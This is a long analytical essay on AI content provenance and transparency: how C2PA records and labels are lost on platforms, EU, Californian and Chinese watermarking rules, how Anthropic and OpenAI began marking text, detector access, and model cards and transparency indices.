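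The platform must read the record before it processes the picture. Platforms shrink and recompress uploads, and *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) explains that this breaks the match with the hash even when the picture looks the same. Many platforms also strip attached data to save bandwidth and protect privacy, because a photo's data can reveal where somebody lives. To keep the record, a company must build an exception into a process that otherwise works well for it.

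Finally, the platform's app must show something to the person looking at the picture, who gains the most from the record but has no say in any of the five stages. The platform risks annoying the people who post, and few users seem likely to choose a social network for its labels.

Losses along such a chain multiply. If each stage passes on the record 80 percent of the time, the share that reaches the viewer is

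0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33.

Two thirds of the records disappear even though every party does fairly well. For 80 percent to reach viewers, each stage would have to succeed almost 96 percent of the time.

The same arithmetic weakens each company's reason to improve. Suppose the generator's owner raises its rate from 80 to 100 percent. If the other four stages also work 80 percent of the time, the share of records that reach viewers rises from 33 to 41 percent. If they work only half the time, it rises from 5 to about 6 percent. So a company has the least reason to improve when the others are making no effort.

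These numbers are illustrative and assume that failures at different stages are unrelated. In practice, many records are lost together. A platform that does not read provenance records, for example, loses all the records that reach it, however carefully they were handled earlier.

### Where the records get lost

Provenance records are often missing from the start because many image generators don't add them. Rijsbosch and colleagues tested 50 widely used generators, making at least two images with each, one from a harmless prompt ("A PhD student") and one from a prompt for an obvious deepfake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They searched the images, the documentation and any public code for machine-readable marks, and found them in 19 of the 50 systems (38 percent). Five of those 19 marked only some of their images.

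Their abstract calls the watermarking in these 38 percent "adequate", which is too generous. The count includes ordinary data fields that anyone can delete, and the researchers doubted that most of the techniques were robust enough for the coming EU rules. Only five systems wrote C2PA records: ChatGPT, Adobe Firefly, Runway, Bing Image Creator and Mistral's Le Chat. The researchers may have missed marks that companies kept secret.

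The share of systems with visible deepfake labels depends on whether removable labels count. Nine systems (18 percent) could put a visible label on the picture, but in five of them users could remove it by ticking a box or paying. The preprint's abstract gives 8 percent, which matches the four systems that always applied a label. The published version, *Missing the Mark* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2026), gives 18 percent. All nine systems labelled every picture, whether or not it was a deepfake.

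Incentives could explain this pattern. Eight of the ten companies running their own models marked their images, compared with 11 of the other 40 systems. Many of those 40 were small apps built on models from a few developers, and the developers' marks often did not carry over to the apps. Rijsbosch and colleagues think companies avoid visible labels because of how the labels affect users, not because of cost or technical difficulty. Some of the smaller companies encouraged users to upgrade by letting paying customers remove the label.

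Platforms lose many of the records that generators do write. Reporters for The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) made a video with Sora, confirmed it had a Content Credential, and posted it to eight platforms with the default settings. None kept the record or let users see it. Only YouTube disclosed anything, with a label inside the video's description that read "Altered or synthetic content" and didn't mention AI.

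The test used a single clip, and not every platform had broken a promise. TikTok and LinkedIn had said they would use the standard to label AI video, but Meta and Pinterest had promised this only for images, and Snapchat had no apparent connection with the standard. The removal of the record from all eight copies is more telling, because it also prevented anyone else from checking the video.

Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, ran a much larger test in October 2025. Over three weeks it published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, platforms that had all promised to label such content. They correctly labelled 169 of the posts, about a third. Pinterest did best, labelling 55 percent. Google and Meta regularly missed pictures from their own AI tools, and TikTok labelled only content made with its own tool.

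In March 2026, Indicator repeated the exercise with more than 200 images and videos from Google's, Meta's and OpenAI's tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67 percent, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105. Every platform except Instagram had improved, though the two audits used different content, which may account for some of the change.

Part of the reason for these results is that companies write and read different formats. IPTC, the International Press Telecommunications Council, is a standards body for the news industry that maintains an older and simpler way of marking a picture as AI-made, a plain data field without a signature. Meta AI used this field. OpenAI and Google put the same information inside C2PA records, but followed different versions of the specification. IPTC's account of what three of the platforms recognised in March shows how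 the formats failed to meet:

| Platform | Meta AI (plain field) | OpenAI (C2PA) | Google (C2PA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pinterest | Yes | Yes | No |
| Instagram | Some | No | No |

If Indicator took equal numbers of items from the three companies, a platform that recognised items from only two of them would score 67 percent, as LinkedIn and Pinterest did. So incompatibility, a technical problem, probably caused most of the remaining loss on those two platforms.

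The same explanation does not excuse Instagram, whose owner, Meta, sits on the C2PA steering committee. Instagram apparently did not read C2PA records, and Meta AI did not seem to write them. A seat on the committee is a poor guide to how a company handles these records. Google and Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn, also had seats when The Washington Post found that their platforms stripped the record from its video. TikTok took a seat in July 2026, according to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026).

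Some platforms had solved the technical part of the problem. Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's work on content authenticity, told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only for "internal purposes" and do not show it to users. The companies that responded to Indicator's first audit did not dispute the findings and described labelling as work in progress.

Outside social media, the records are rarer still. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026) reports that a web crawler examined 6,845 images on websites on July 1, 2026, and found records on 15, or 0.22 percent. Thirteen were valid. One failed because the file was changed after signing, and the other because its certificate had expired.

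Even this count slightly overstates ordinary use, because four of the 15 images were on IPTC's own website. The signatures came from OpenAI, Adobe, Canva and IPTC, and none came from a camera maker. The crawl does not measure how often records are lost, since most of the other 6,830 pictures probably never had one. It does show that readers can't treat a missing record as a warning, because they would have to distrust more than 99 percent of the pictures on those sites, including nearly all the real ones.

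### Meta's labels on real photographs

Showing a label can also cause problems, as Meta found in 2024. That May, it began labeling posts "Made with AI" when it found standard AI marks in the file or when the poster said they had used AI. Photographers soon complained that the label was appearing on real photographs. Wccftech's *Photographers Are Upset, As Meta Messes Up Image Labeling* mentions a picture of a cricket tournament and a basketball picture by Pete Souza, a former White House photographer.

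The marks often correctly recorded that an AI tool had been used, but the resulting labels gave viewers a false impression of the whole image. Several Photoshop tools added a mark even when AI had touched less than 1 percent of the final image, according to PetaPixel's *Instagram Changes ‘Made with AI’ Label to ‘AI Info’ After Widespread Backlash* (2024). Meta acknowledged that minor retouching had triggered the label. Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback* notes that this surprised many of the people who received it.

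In July 2024, Meta changed the label to "AI info", which people could click to learn more. In September, according to PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* (2024), Meta announced that it would move the label for AI-edited posts into the post's menu, where it would look less like a penalty for photographers who had used an AI feature on a real photo. Both changes were fairer to photographers but made the label less informative at a glance.

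PetaPixel identified the underlying incentive problem, which is that labels based on provenance marks most affect people whose software writes them. A photographer who removes a speck of dust in Photoshop may get a label, while somebody who invents an entire scene with a program that writes no marks does not. The photographer can avoid the label by deleting the record, so the system gives honest users a reason to stop using it.

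Better data would help with some of this. A C2PA record can already distinguish between creating a picture and editing it, and a platform could word its labels accordingly. But somebody still has to decide how much to tell viewers about AI editing, and photographers, viewers and platforms have different interests.

Labels can also reach people on a very large scale. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025) reports that over 29 days in October 2024, the "AI info" label appeared on users' screens more than a trillion times on Instagram and more than 380 billion times on Facebook. These totals do not measure what share of AI content had a label, and Meta counted a view whenever the label appeared, whether or not anyone noticed it.

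Users clicked on the label or took some other action only six or seven times for every 100,000 views, or about 60 million times on Instagram and 26 million times on Facebook. A notice inside a menu will therefore probably reach very few viewers.

### Are the records secure enough to show?

The best technical argument for holding back comes from Golaszewski and colleagues, mostly at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. In April 2026 they published what they describe as the first comprehensive independent security analysis of C2PA. The coalition claims that validators can detect changes to the record and to the parts of the file that the hash covers. The researchers added three goals they consider essential: the camera or program that signs a file and the validator should agree on the time-stamp, different validators should reach the same verdict, and validators should detect a change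 to any part of the file. They concluded that the specifications and the products they tested achieved none of the five goals.

They demonstrated several of the faults on real files:

- Validators do not have to check whether the issuer has revoked a certificate, as issuers do when a key is no longer safe. Nikon revoked the certificate of the camera that had signed Horshack's AI image in November 2025. Months later, one approved validator still showed the signature as valid while another showed it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation.
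- An attacker can replace the time-stamp, because nothing in the signed data refers to it.
- The standard lets a signer leave parts of the file outside the hash. Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone left the location there, and the researchers inserted a false location without the validator noticing.
- A picture from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed.

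The coalition's programme for approving products did not catch these problems. C2PA describes the programme as a way to hold companies to the specification and give the public confidence in their products. Golaszewski and colleagues found that it relied largely on companies' reports about themselves and did not examine how a product worked or its source code. C2PA acknowledged in its 2025 explainer that it had not itself requested any independent review of the specifications.

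These faults matter most to people who want to prove that a photograph is real, such as a newspaper editor or a lawyer presenting one in court. The researchers advise against relying on C2PA for this yet, and their evidence supports that advice. A badge that makes a forged photograph look authentic could do more harm than no badge.

The faults matter less for labelling AI pictures. Someone who wants to pass off an AI picture as a photograph rarely needs to forge a record, because deleting the existing one is easy. A forger can still give a fake picture a camera's signature, as Horshack did, or try to discredit a real photograph by replacing its record with a misleading one. But if a platform finds an OpenAI record on a picture of a flood, it has good reason to tell viewers that AI made the picture, even if the time-stamp might be wrong.

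This distinction partly resolves the researchers' disagreement with Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, who told Indicator that platforms have the talent to adopt C2PA immediately and "simply need the will to prioritize it". Quinn is probably right about labels for AI content, where several platforms already read the records. The security analysis gives platforms a better reason to wait before presenting a camera's record as proof that a picture is genuine.

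### How much better engineering would fix

Better engineering would fix the incompatible formats. IPTC recommends that AI companies write both its own field and a C2PA record. IPTC has an interest in promoting its format, but the advice is easy to follow. Following it would have helped LinkedIn recognise Meta's pictures, and software that read C2PA records more fully would have helped Pinterest recognise Google's. Both platforms might then have labelled nearly everything in the March audit.

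Engineers could also repair most of the security faults. Golaszewski and colleagues proposed specific changes, including compulsory checks for revoked certificates and time-stamps firmly tied to the content. They report that Google's Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the specification, from January 2026, adopted some of these changes. Version 2.4, from April, addressed none of their remaining concerns. The repairs are technical, but the coalition's members have to agree to them, and somebody would have to carry out and pay for the proposed independent audits.

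C2PA already specifies a way to recover records that platforms strip out. The generator embeds an invisible watermark containing an identifier in the picture and stores a copy of the record in an online repository. A validator that finds the watermark can fetch the record. If there is no watermark, the validator can search with a fingerprint, a summary of the picture's content that stays similar after compression. Fingerprints can match the wrong picture, so C2PA recommends that a person check the result. This recovery process is optional, and it requires somebody to run the repository and the platform to look up the picture.

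Suppose the record were perfect by the standard of section 1, so that it could not be forged or lost by accident, every program could read it, and it was free to use. The companies behind many of the 31 unmarked image generators could still leave it out to please their customers, and a platform could still read it without telling viewers what it found. If Tom wanted people to believe in the flood, he would choose a generator that left the record out, and making the record more reliable would give him even more reason to do so.

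Different incentives would change these choices, and Meta has begun to shift the incentives for people who post. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, reports that on December 2, 2026, Facebook and Instagram announced compulsory labels for realistic AI images, video and audio. Meta's earlier rules had exempted images. The company will now limit the reach of unlabelled AI posts it detects and stop recommending repeat offenders to new accounts.

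Meta's penalty for hiding the use of AI deters people only if Meta catches them often enough. Suppose a label reduces a post's views by 10 percent and the penalty reduces them by 50 percent. Hiding the use of AI then gets a post more views on average if Meta detects fewer than one in five unlabelled posts. In March, Instagram labelled one in seven of the images that Indicator had made with Google's, Meta's and OpenAI's tools, which suggests that Meta's detection rate is below that threshold.

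## What changed when the law required AI output to be marked?

In August 2026, EU law began requiring companies to mark AI output. Anthropic and OpenAI then started marking their models' text, which they had left unmarked for years. Both used methods close to ones researchers had already published. The law has so far done much less to help people read the marks or to let outsiders check that the marks work.

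Section 2 attributed OpenAI's long delay mainly to incentives. The EU's rule is a good test of that explanation because the obligation changed abruptly while the technique barely changed.

### What Article 50(2) requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act applies to providers, the companies that develop an AI system and put it on the EU market. If the system generates synthetic audio, images, video or text, the provider must ensure that its output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated", as quoted by CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow. The mark can be invisible to people. A separate paragraph requires deployers, who use AI systems professionally, to disclose that deepfakes and some text on matters of public interest are AI-generated.

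*欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes two exemptions. One covers systems that only help with editing and do not substantially change the user's input. The other covers systems that the law authorises to detect or prevent crime. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, also reports an exception for very short text.

Article 50(2) requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, but only "as far as this is technically feasible", and it lets providers take cost and the state of the art into account. The feasibility condition weakens the objections OpenAI raised in 2024, when it treated the ease of removing a watermark as a reason not to release one. Under the article, ease of removal only limits how robust the watermark has to be.

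The duty took effect on August 2, 2026. An amending law gave providers until December 2 to mark the output of systems already on the EU market. *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (Ball, 2026) identifies that law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. Nobody has to mark content that was public before August.

A provider that breaks the rule risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The percentage sets the maximum for any company with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. If that company expected marking to cost it €30 million in lost customers, the expected fine would exceed that loss if the chance of receiving the maximum fine was above 5 percent. The incentive to comply therefore depends heavily on whether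 a regulator would notice a violation.

### The Code of Practice

Article 50(2) does not specify how to mark AI output. Independent experts wrote a Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content to explain how, and it came out in June 2026, less than two months before the duty began.

Signing is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content*, signatories can rely on the Code to show that they comply with the law, provided the Commission and the AI Board, a body of national representatives, judge it adequate. Both have since done so. A company that does not sign must show compliance another way. It may have to compare its own measures with the Code's, and it can expect more requests for information.

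About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, and the European Commission listed 266 by November 18. Of these, 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers, so 56 had signed both.

The totals are a poor guide to how much AI output carries a mark. The provider list includes Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, which together account for a large share of the world's chatbot use, but also Lufthansa and the provincial council of Barcelona. Adobe, Amazon, Midjourney and xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, were not on it. A company that has not signed may still mark its output. Adobe, for example, has long attached provenance records to its images.

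The Code does not name a marking technique. According to *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday, 2025; later updated to cover the events of 2026), this is because no single technique yet has all four properties the article requires. Until common benchmarks exist, each provider tests its marks by its own methods.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI did

Before the law required AI output to be marked, few companies used invisible watermarks. *AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) lists only Google, Meta and Amazon as companies known to have deployed them by September 2025. It describes only Google's as covering text.

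Anthropic signed the Code in July 2026 and announced in August that new Claude models would use a version of Google's SynthID-Text. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) says the company was doing this "to comply with the EU AI Act". The law firm Barnes & Thornburg noticed that the change first appeared in a help page update, without a product announcement, and took this as a sign that Anthropic saw it as compliance rather than a new feature.

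Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide, even though the law covers only part of the world. It says it has no durable way yet to limit the mark by region and is still looking at other approaches, so the mark may not stay worldwide.

OpenAI was still "working to expand" its marks to text in August, in OpenAI's own words. When it limited textGrain's default use to the EU in October, it said it wanted "room to learn from real-world use and feedback", as Rijo reported. By early December, the two companies' policies on text compared as follows:

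| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Marked by default | Text from all 19 listed Claude models, worldwide | Eligible text from ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, in the EU |
| Developers who build on the models | Get marked text and cannot turn it off | Get unmarked text unless they turn marking on |
| Who can use the detector | Eligible organisations, in a private preview | Researchers and expert organisations that OpenAI approves |

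OpenAI can limit its watermark to the EU, while Anthropic says it can't do so durably. Their treatment of developers may explain the difference. An American business can build a product on Claude or GPT and sell it to readers in France, and the model's owner may not know where the text ends up. Anthropic avoids this problem by marking everything. OpenAI leaves such customers to "decide how watermarking fits their transparency obligations", but by the argument of section 2, they have little reason to choose a mark unless they think the law requires them to.

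Anthropic had shipped its watermark by the December deadline. In August it promised to extend it to older models over the coming months, and its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now lists them all, back to Claude Opus 3 from 2024. On six of the older models, the mark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how freely the model picks its words.

OpenAI's position is less clear. Its October announcement promised marks in the EU "over the coming weeks" without specifying which models or what text would be eligible. On November 6, TIMEWELL (2026), a Japanese company's column on AI, still could not confirm that the marks had reached individual users. Outsiders cannot check by testing ChatGPT text without access to OpenAI's detector.

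### Was it the law?

Both companies gave the AI Act as their reason. A company has little motive to invent a legal duty, though it may prefer to blame the EU for a change that some customers dislike. OpenAI's treatment of different kinds of content is better evidence because the company, its leaders and most of its customers were the same in each case.

OpenAI began attaching provenance records to its images in 2024. In May 2026, before any EU or Californian duty was in force, *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) announced that OpenAI was also adding Google's invisible SynthID watermark to images and offering a checking tool that anyone could use. Supported audio followed on July 31, two days before the EU duty began, so the law may well explain that timing. OpenAI marked text last, and by default only where a law required it.

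California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day as the EU duty, after the state postponed it from January to match. It requires large providers to put hidden marks in images, video and audio, but not in text. OpenAI left ChatGPT's text unmarked in California, which it would have had no particular reason to do if it had started marking text because the technique was ready.

The case has weaknesses. OpenAI also said it considered text harder to mark, which would justify a cautious start in one region regardless of the law. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, so companies may have worked on marks for images partly because they knew a duty to mark them was coming. And Google put a watermark in Gemini's text when no law in force required it.

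Researchers can also reply, largely correctly, that the law could demand marks only because they had made marking feasible. Article 50(2) requires marking only as far as the state of the art allows, so without a workable text watermark it would have required almost nothing of chatbot providers. Anthropic did not have to invent a method, because Google had published SynthID-Text in *Nature* in 2024. The software news site InfoQ (2026) reports that marking adds no delay and does not raise the price for Claude's customers.

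Still, technical feasibility can't fully explain the timing. OpenAI had a prototype in November 2022, and Google's method was public from 2024, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI announced a text watermark for its products until the legal duty had begun. Good technique was necessary, but without the duty it had been enough only for Google.

The law also prompted some of the technical work. Fan traces textGrain to Article 50(2), and Mistral described its own text watermark in the week of the December deadline. Companies that must use a watermark have a reason to want one that raises fewer false alarms and doesn't alter their models' writing.

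### California and China

California's law is narrower than the EU's but more specific about detection. A provider with more than a million monthly users must offer a public tool that detects its marks, usable through a website and by other software. The penalty is $5,000 per violation. Fábrega and colleagues note that the law requires the hidden mark to include details such as the date and time of creation. These details fit easily in a signed record but are hard to fit in a text watermark, which can usually hold only a few bits. The law avoids this conflict because it doesn't cover text.

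China's rules on labelling AI-generated content, in force since September 1, 2025, put more weight on what people see. Services must add visible labels to much of their AI content and hidden labels to the file's metadata. Platforms must check for the hidden labels and tell users what they find, which creates a duty at the stage where many provenance records disappear (see section 3). The rules encourage invisible watermarks but don't require them, so text copied from a chatbot may carry no mark.

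### Who can read the marks?

A mark helps the public only if somebody can detect it. In August 2026, Indicator and WITNESS, a human rights organisation that specialises in video, looked for detectors from thirteen companies whose tools generate images, video or sound. The companies included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and smaller firms such as the music generator Suno. Seven did not appear to have a dedicated public detector. Only one of the other six had a detector that recognised every image from the company's own tool.

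Indicator described the seven missing detectors as an apparent breach of current law. This is more plausible for California, whose law applied immediately, than for the EU. There, existing systems had until December to comply, and only signatories of the Code had specifically agreed to build a detector. Some of the missing detectors may have become available since. The failures of the detectors that were available are harder to excuse, because recognising an unaltered picture from the developer's own generator is the easiest test of a detector.

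The public has even less access to detection for text than for images. Anyone can check a picture with OpenAI's public tool, but ordinary readers cannot check a paragraph with OpenAI's or Anthropic's text detector. The companies have reasons to restrict access, as section 2 explained, and Anthropic accepts applications from schools, journalists, fact-checkers and civil society groups, among others. But Ball is still right that a provider can comply fully with Article 50(2) while the friend who receives a marked image in a group chat learns nothing from the mark.

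There is also no shared detector. Each company has its own key, and Anthropic's detector cannot recognise text from ChatGPT. A teacher who suspects that a student used some chatbot, without knowing which, would need access to several detectors, and their errors would add up. Suppose five companies each gave the teacher a detector with a false positive rate of 1 percent, and that the errors were unrelated. The chance that at least one of them would flag an honest essay is

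1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.049.

Among the 900 honest essays in section 2's example, the number wrongly flagged would rise from about 9 to about 44. A shared service could bring the number back to about 9 by holding each detector to a false positive rate of 0.2 percent, but it would then miss more of the marked essays. Five rival companies would also have to agree to this, and the Act does not clearly require them to.

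A shared detector would be more useful now than before the law. If someone removes a watermark by having a different chatbot rewrite the text, and that chatbot also marks its output, the new version carries the second company's mark instead. A detector that checked for both companies' marks would still find one.

### Is marking only symbolic compliance?

Nemecek and colleagues argue that watermarking risks becoming symbolic compliance, in which companies follow the wording of a rule but do little to serve its purpose. A company gains a reputation for responsibility by announcing a watermark, but it gains much less by making the watermark robust or letting outsiders test it, and may lose users if it does. The researchers therefore expect companies to do the minimum unless somebody sets a standard, independently checks that companies meet it, and punishes those that don't.

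A small test of Google's and Meta's watermarks, using five samples each of text, audio, images and video, supported this. The detectors found the mark in 9 of the 10 original text and audio samples, but in only 1 of 20 altered versions. For images and video, they found it in all 10 originals and 19 of 20 altered versions.

The text result is less damning than it looks. Nemecek and colleagues call the changes "benign edits", but for text these were complete paraphrases and summaries written by GPT-4o, another company's model, and a summary keeps little of the original wording. They also had to test an open Google model because they could not get detection scores for Gemini. The contrast with images still shows that a law could reasonably require much sturdier marks in pictures than in prose. Text marks will remain removable in any case. CREATe reports that soon after Anthropic's announcement,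 a developer released a tool that he says strips the watermark from Claude's text.

The law does not settle how sturdy is sturdy enough. Fábrega and colleagues examined 43 bills and laws from the United States and the EU, published between 2022 and the start of 2025, and compared their wording with what the technology can do. They found several mismatches:

- Fourteen of the documents required providers to mark output, and all of them stated the duty in terms broad enough to be impossible if taken literally. The first sentence of *Moby-Dick*, for example, leaves a model no room for a watermark.
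- Only two of the fourteen mentioned how anyone would detect a hidden mark, and both were Californian. Read literally, the others could accept a watermark that nobody can find.
- Six of the documents wanted marks to be as robust as is technically feasible. This standard moves whenever the technology does. It is also unclear at any one moment, because one image watermark may survive cropping but not compression, and another the reverse.
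- None explained how a regulator could prove a violation with detectors that make mistakes.

The AI Act does better than most on the second point, since it at least requires output to be "detectable", though it doesn't say by whom. But its exemption for tools that only assist with editing doesn't match how text watermarks work. The exemption depends on what the tool does to a person's work, while the watermark depends on how many words the model chose. If Claude corrects a few commas in an essay, there may be too little marked text to detect, but if it translates the same essay, it chooses every word and the translation carries a full mark, even though a person had all the ideas.

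Vague wording is common in statutes. Nemecek and colleagues give the example of the Americans with Disabilities Act, which names no standard for websites. Its implementing rules do name one, and website owners can be held to it. Nobody has yet written equivalent rules for watermarks. Nemecek and colleagues propose a public set of tests, laboratories independent of the companies to run them, and penalties for companies that fail the tests or refuse to take them. A regulator could then require a minimum detection rate at a fixed false positive rate after a stated amount of editing.

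Their draft scorecard shows how much difference this would make. It gives full marks for detecting at least 95 percent of marked text with a false positive rate of 1 percent, which textGrain roughly achieves on unedited psychology passages of 400 tokens. It also gives full marks for losing less than 5 percent of detections when someone swaps in synonyms. By OpenAI's figures, replacing a tenth of the words lowered textGrain's detection rate by 26 percentage points. OpenAI published both results, but no regulator has decided whether that drop is acceptable.

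Independent testing also matters because a company can build a product to pass a known test. Nemecek and colleagues recall that Volkswagen's diesel engines passed the official laboratory test for years, until outsiders measured their emissions on the road. A watermark could also do well on sample essays but badly on what people actually write.

The proposed testing would burden small developers, and a government could use a mark that nobody can remove to trace who wrote what. Nemecek and colleagues would have certified watermarks identify only the model, never the user. They also discuss the worry that labelling some misleading content may make people trust the rest more, and reply that disclosing a watermark's failures would prevent false confidence. That reply is weak for ordinary readers, because few of them will ever look up a watermark's failure rate.

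Claude's text now carries a signal that it lacked a year earlier, so "symbolic" is too strong a word for what has happened so far. Anthropic also applied the signal more widely than the law required, which minimal compliance alone would not explain. The criticism does fit the parts of the system that the law left vague. Companies have decided for themselves how robust their text marks should be, and outsiders can't verify the results without permission.

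Enforcement had hardly begun by early December 2026. There appear to have been no fines under Article 50, but the duty was only days old for systems that were on the market before August. Poland's AI office, which 凤凰网 describes as the first national enforcement body in the EU to be fully set up, opened on October 28. It can inspect companies, order them to correct violations or stop using a system, and fine them. An office with access to a company's detector could fairly easily identify a chatbot with no watermark. To fine a company for a weak watermark, it would first have to decide how weak is too weak, and the EU's common standards for marking and detection were still being written.

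## Did model cards make AI developers more open?

Model cards made it normal for AI developers to publish a document alongside a model, but did much less to make developers reveal what they would rather keep quiet. A model card is a short, structured document that describes what a model is for, how its developer tested it and where it fails. Writing one takes no special software or cooperation from other companies, so model cards avoid the obstacles that held back provenance records. They depend on the developer's willingness to publish bad results.

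Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) and presented it at a conference in January 2019. Electronic components came with datasheets, but a company choosing a machine learning model often had no way of knowing which people it would work poorly for. People usually discovered a model's systematic errors only after it was in use, as when Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face recognition systems could not detect her face.

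### A card for a fictional classifier

The proposal has nine sections. Suppose a company called Calder sells CallSort, a classifier that listens to calls to a pharmacy's phone line and moves urgent ones to the front of the queue. Its card might look like this:

| Section | Entry for CallSort |
|---|---|
| Model details | Version 2, by Calder, with an address for questions |
| Intended use | Ordering calls to pharmacies; not for emergency numbers |
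| Factors | The caller's age and first language |
| Metrics | Share of urgent calls that the model misses |
| Evaluation data | 1,000 urgent calls, identified by pharmacists |
| Training data | 60,000 calls from one pharmacy chain; recordings confidential |
| Quantitative analyses | Results by age, by language, and by both together |
| Ethical considerations | A missed call can delay treatment |
| Caveats and recommendations | No tests yet on calls from children |

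The quantitative analyses are the heart of the proposal. Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to break results down by group, and by combinations of groups. Calder's results might be:

| Callers | Urgent calls | Missed | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 70, English as first language | 700 | 14 | 2% |
| Under 70, English as second language | 150 | 6 | 4% |
| 70 and over, English as first language | 125 | 5 | 4% |
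| 70 and over, English as second language | 25 | 10 | 40% |
| All callers | 1,000 | 35 | 3.5% |

CallSort's overall figure looks good. It misses 10 percent of urgent calls from people aged 70 and over, and about 9 percent from people with English as a second language. Only a breakdown by age and language together shows that it fails one small group badly. Mitchell and colleagues illustrated the same point with a failed 1976 lawsuit, in which Emma DeGraffenreid accused General Motors of not hiring Black women. The judges reasoned that the company hired both women and Black people. However, the women it hired were white and the Black people it hired were men.

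Calder would prefer to leave out the 40 percent, and it has a reasonable excuse: the figure comes from only 25 calls, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 23 to 59 percent. Under the proposal, Calder would print the result with its margin of error. But if it printed only the 3.5 percent, the card would still look complete, and readers couldn't tell that the 40 percent was missing.

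Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a model card's usefulness and accuracy "relies on the integrity of the creator(s) of the card itself". They doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards tightly enough to prevent misleading ones, and recommended other checks, including third-party audits. They also accepted that companies would keep some training details secret.

The two example cards in "Model Cards for Model Reporting" were candid. One showed that a smile detector wrongly classified older men as smiling much more often than it did other people. The other showed that the first version of a tool for detecting toxic comments had performed poorly on text containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian". However, the smile detector was a demonstration, and the second card also showed better results for version 5, so the tool's developer had less to lose by disclosing the earlier fault.

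### What developers left blank

Model cards spread quickly on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined the 74,970 models on the site in October 2022 and found cards for 32,111, or 43 percent. Those models accounted for 90.5 percent of downloads.

Many of the cards contained little. The researchers used keywords to find out which of the standard sections each card had:

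| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers mostly described how they had built a model, which helps other developers reuse it. They were much less likely to give reasons not to use it. When they did report test results, they tended to give overall figures for the whole test set, like CallSort's 3.5 percent, and leave out the breakdown by group that had been the main purpose of the proposal.

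Lack of effort explains some of the blanks. Of the 639 cards with an environmental impact section, 542 had text matching a template that two automated model-building tools filled in for the developer. Better software can therefore complete a card when the information is easy to measure and not embarrassing. Software could also calculate CallSort's results by group, but Calder could delete the row before publishing.

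Liang and colleagues also tested whether a good card benefits the developer. A Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. The researchers then compared these models' weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the new cards were added with those of 92 similar models whose cards they had not changed.

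Liang and colleagues added model cards in two batches, a week apart. Downloads of the 26 models in the first batch rose by 2.2 percent, against 2.4 percent in the comparison group. Downloads of the 16 models in the second batch rose by 29 percent (95 percent confidence interval 10.6 to 47.5 percent), while the comparison group did not change significantly. The researchers suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch, but this is not very convincing, because the three weeks after the second batch also included Thanksgiving. The experiment leaves open whether cards attract users at all, and it did not test what happens when a card contains an unflattering result.

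A smaller study suggests that model cards still emphasize technical detail. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 Hugging Face cards and found that more than 90 percent covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. Only about 60 percent mentioned unsuitable uses, and about 20 percent discussed how to interpret the model's workings. The high figure for evaluation is not good evidence of improvement since 2022, because the two studies used different samples and scoring methods.

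### How open are the largest developers?

The companies behind the leading models publish longer documents, often called system cards, that describe tests and safeguards. Length is a poor measure of openness, so researchers at Stanford and other universities created the Foundation Model Transparency Index. It scores developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products are built on, using 100 yes-or-no indicators. These cover what went into the model (such as data and computing power), the model itself, and its use after release.

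For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) asked companies to submit a report answering each indicator, and compiled reports themselves for six important companies that did not. Two researchers scored every answer separately, agreeing 89 percent of the time, and settled their differences by discussion. Companies could then dispute their scores or disclose more, and this raised the average score by nearly 10 points.

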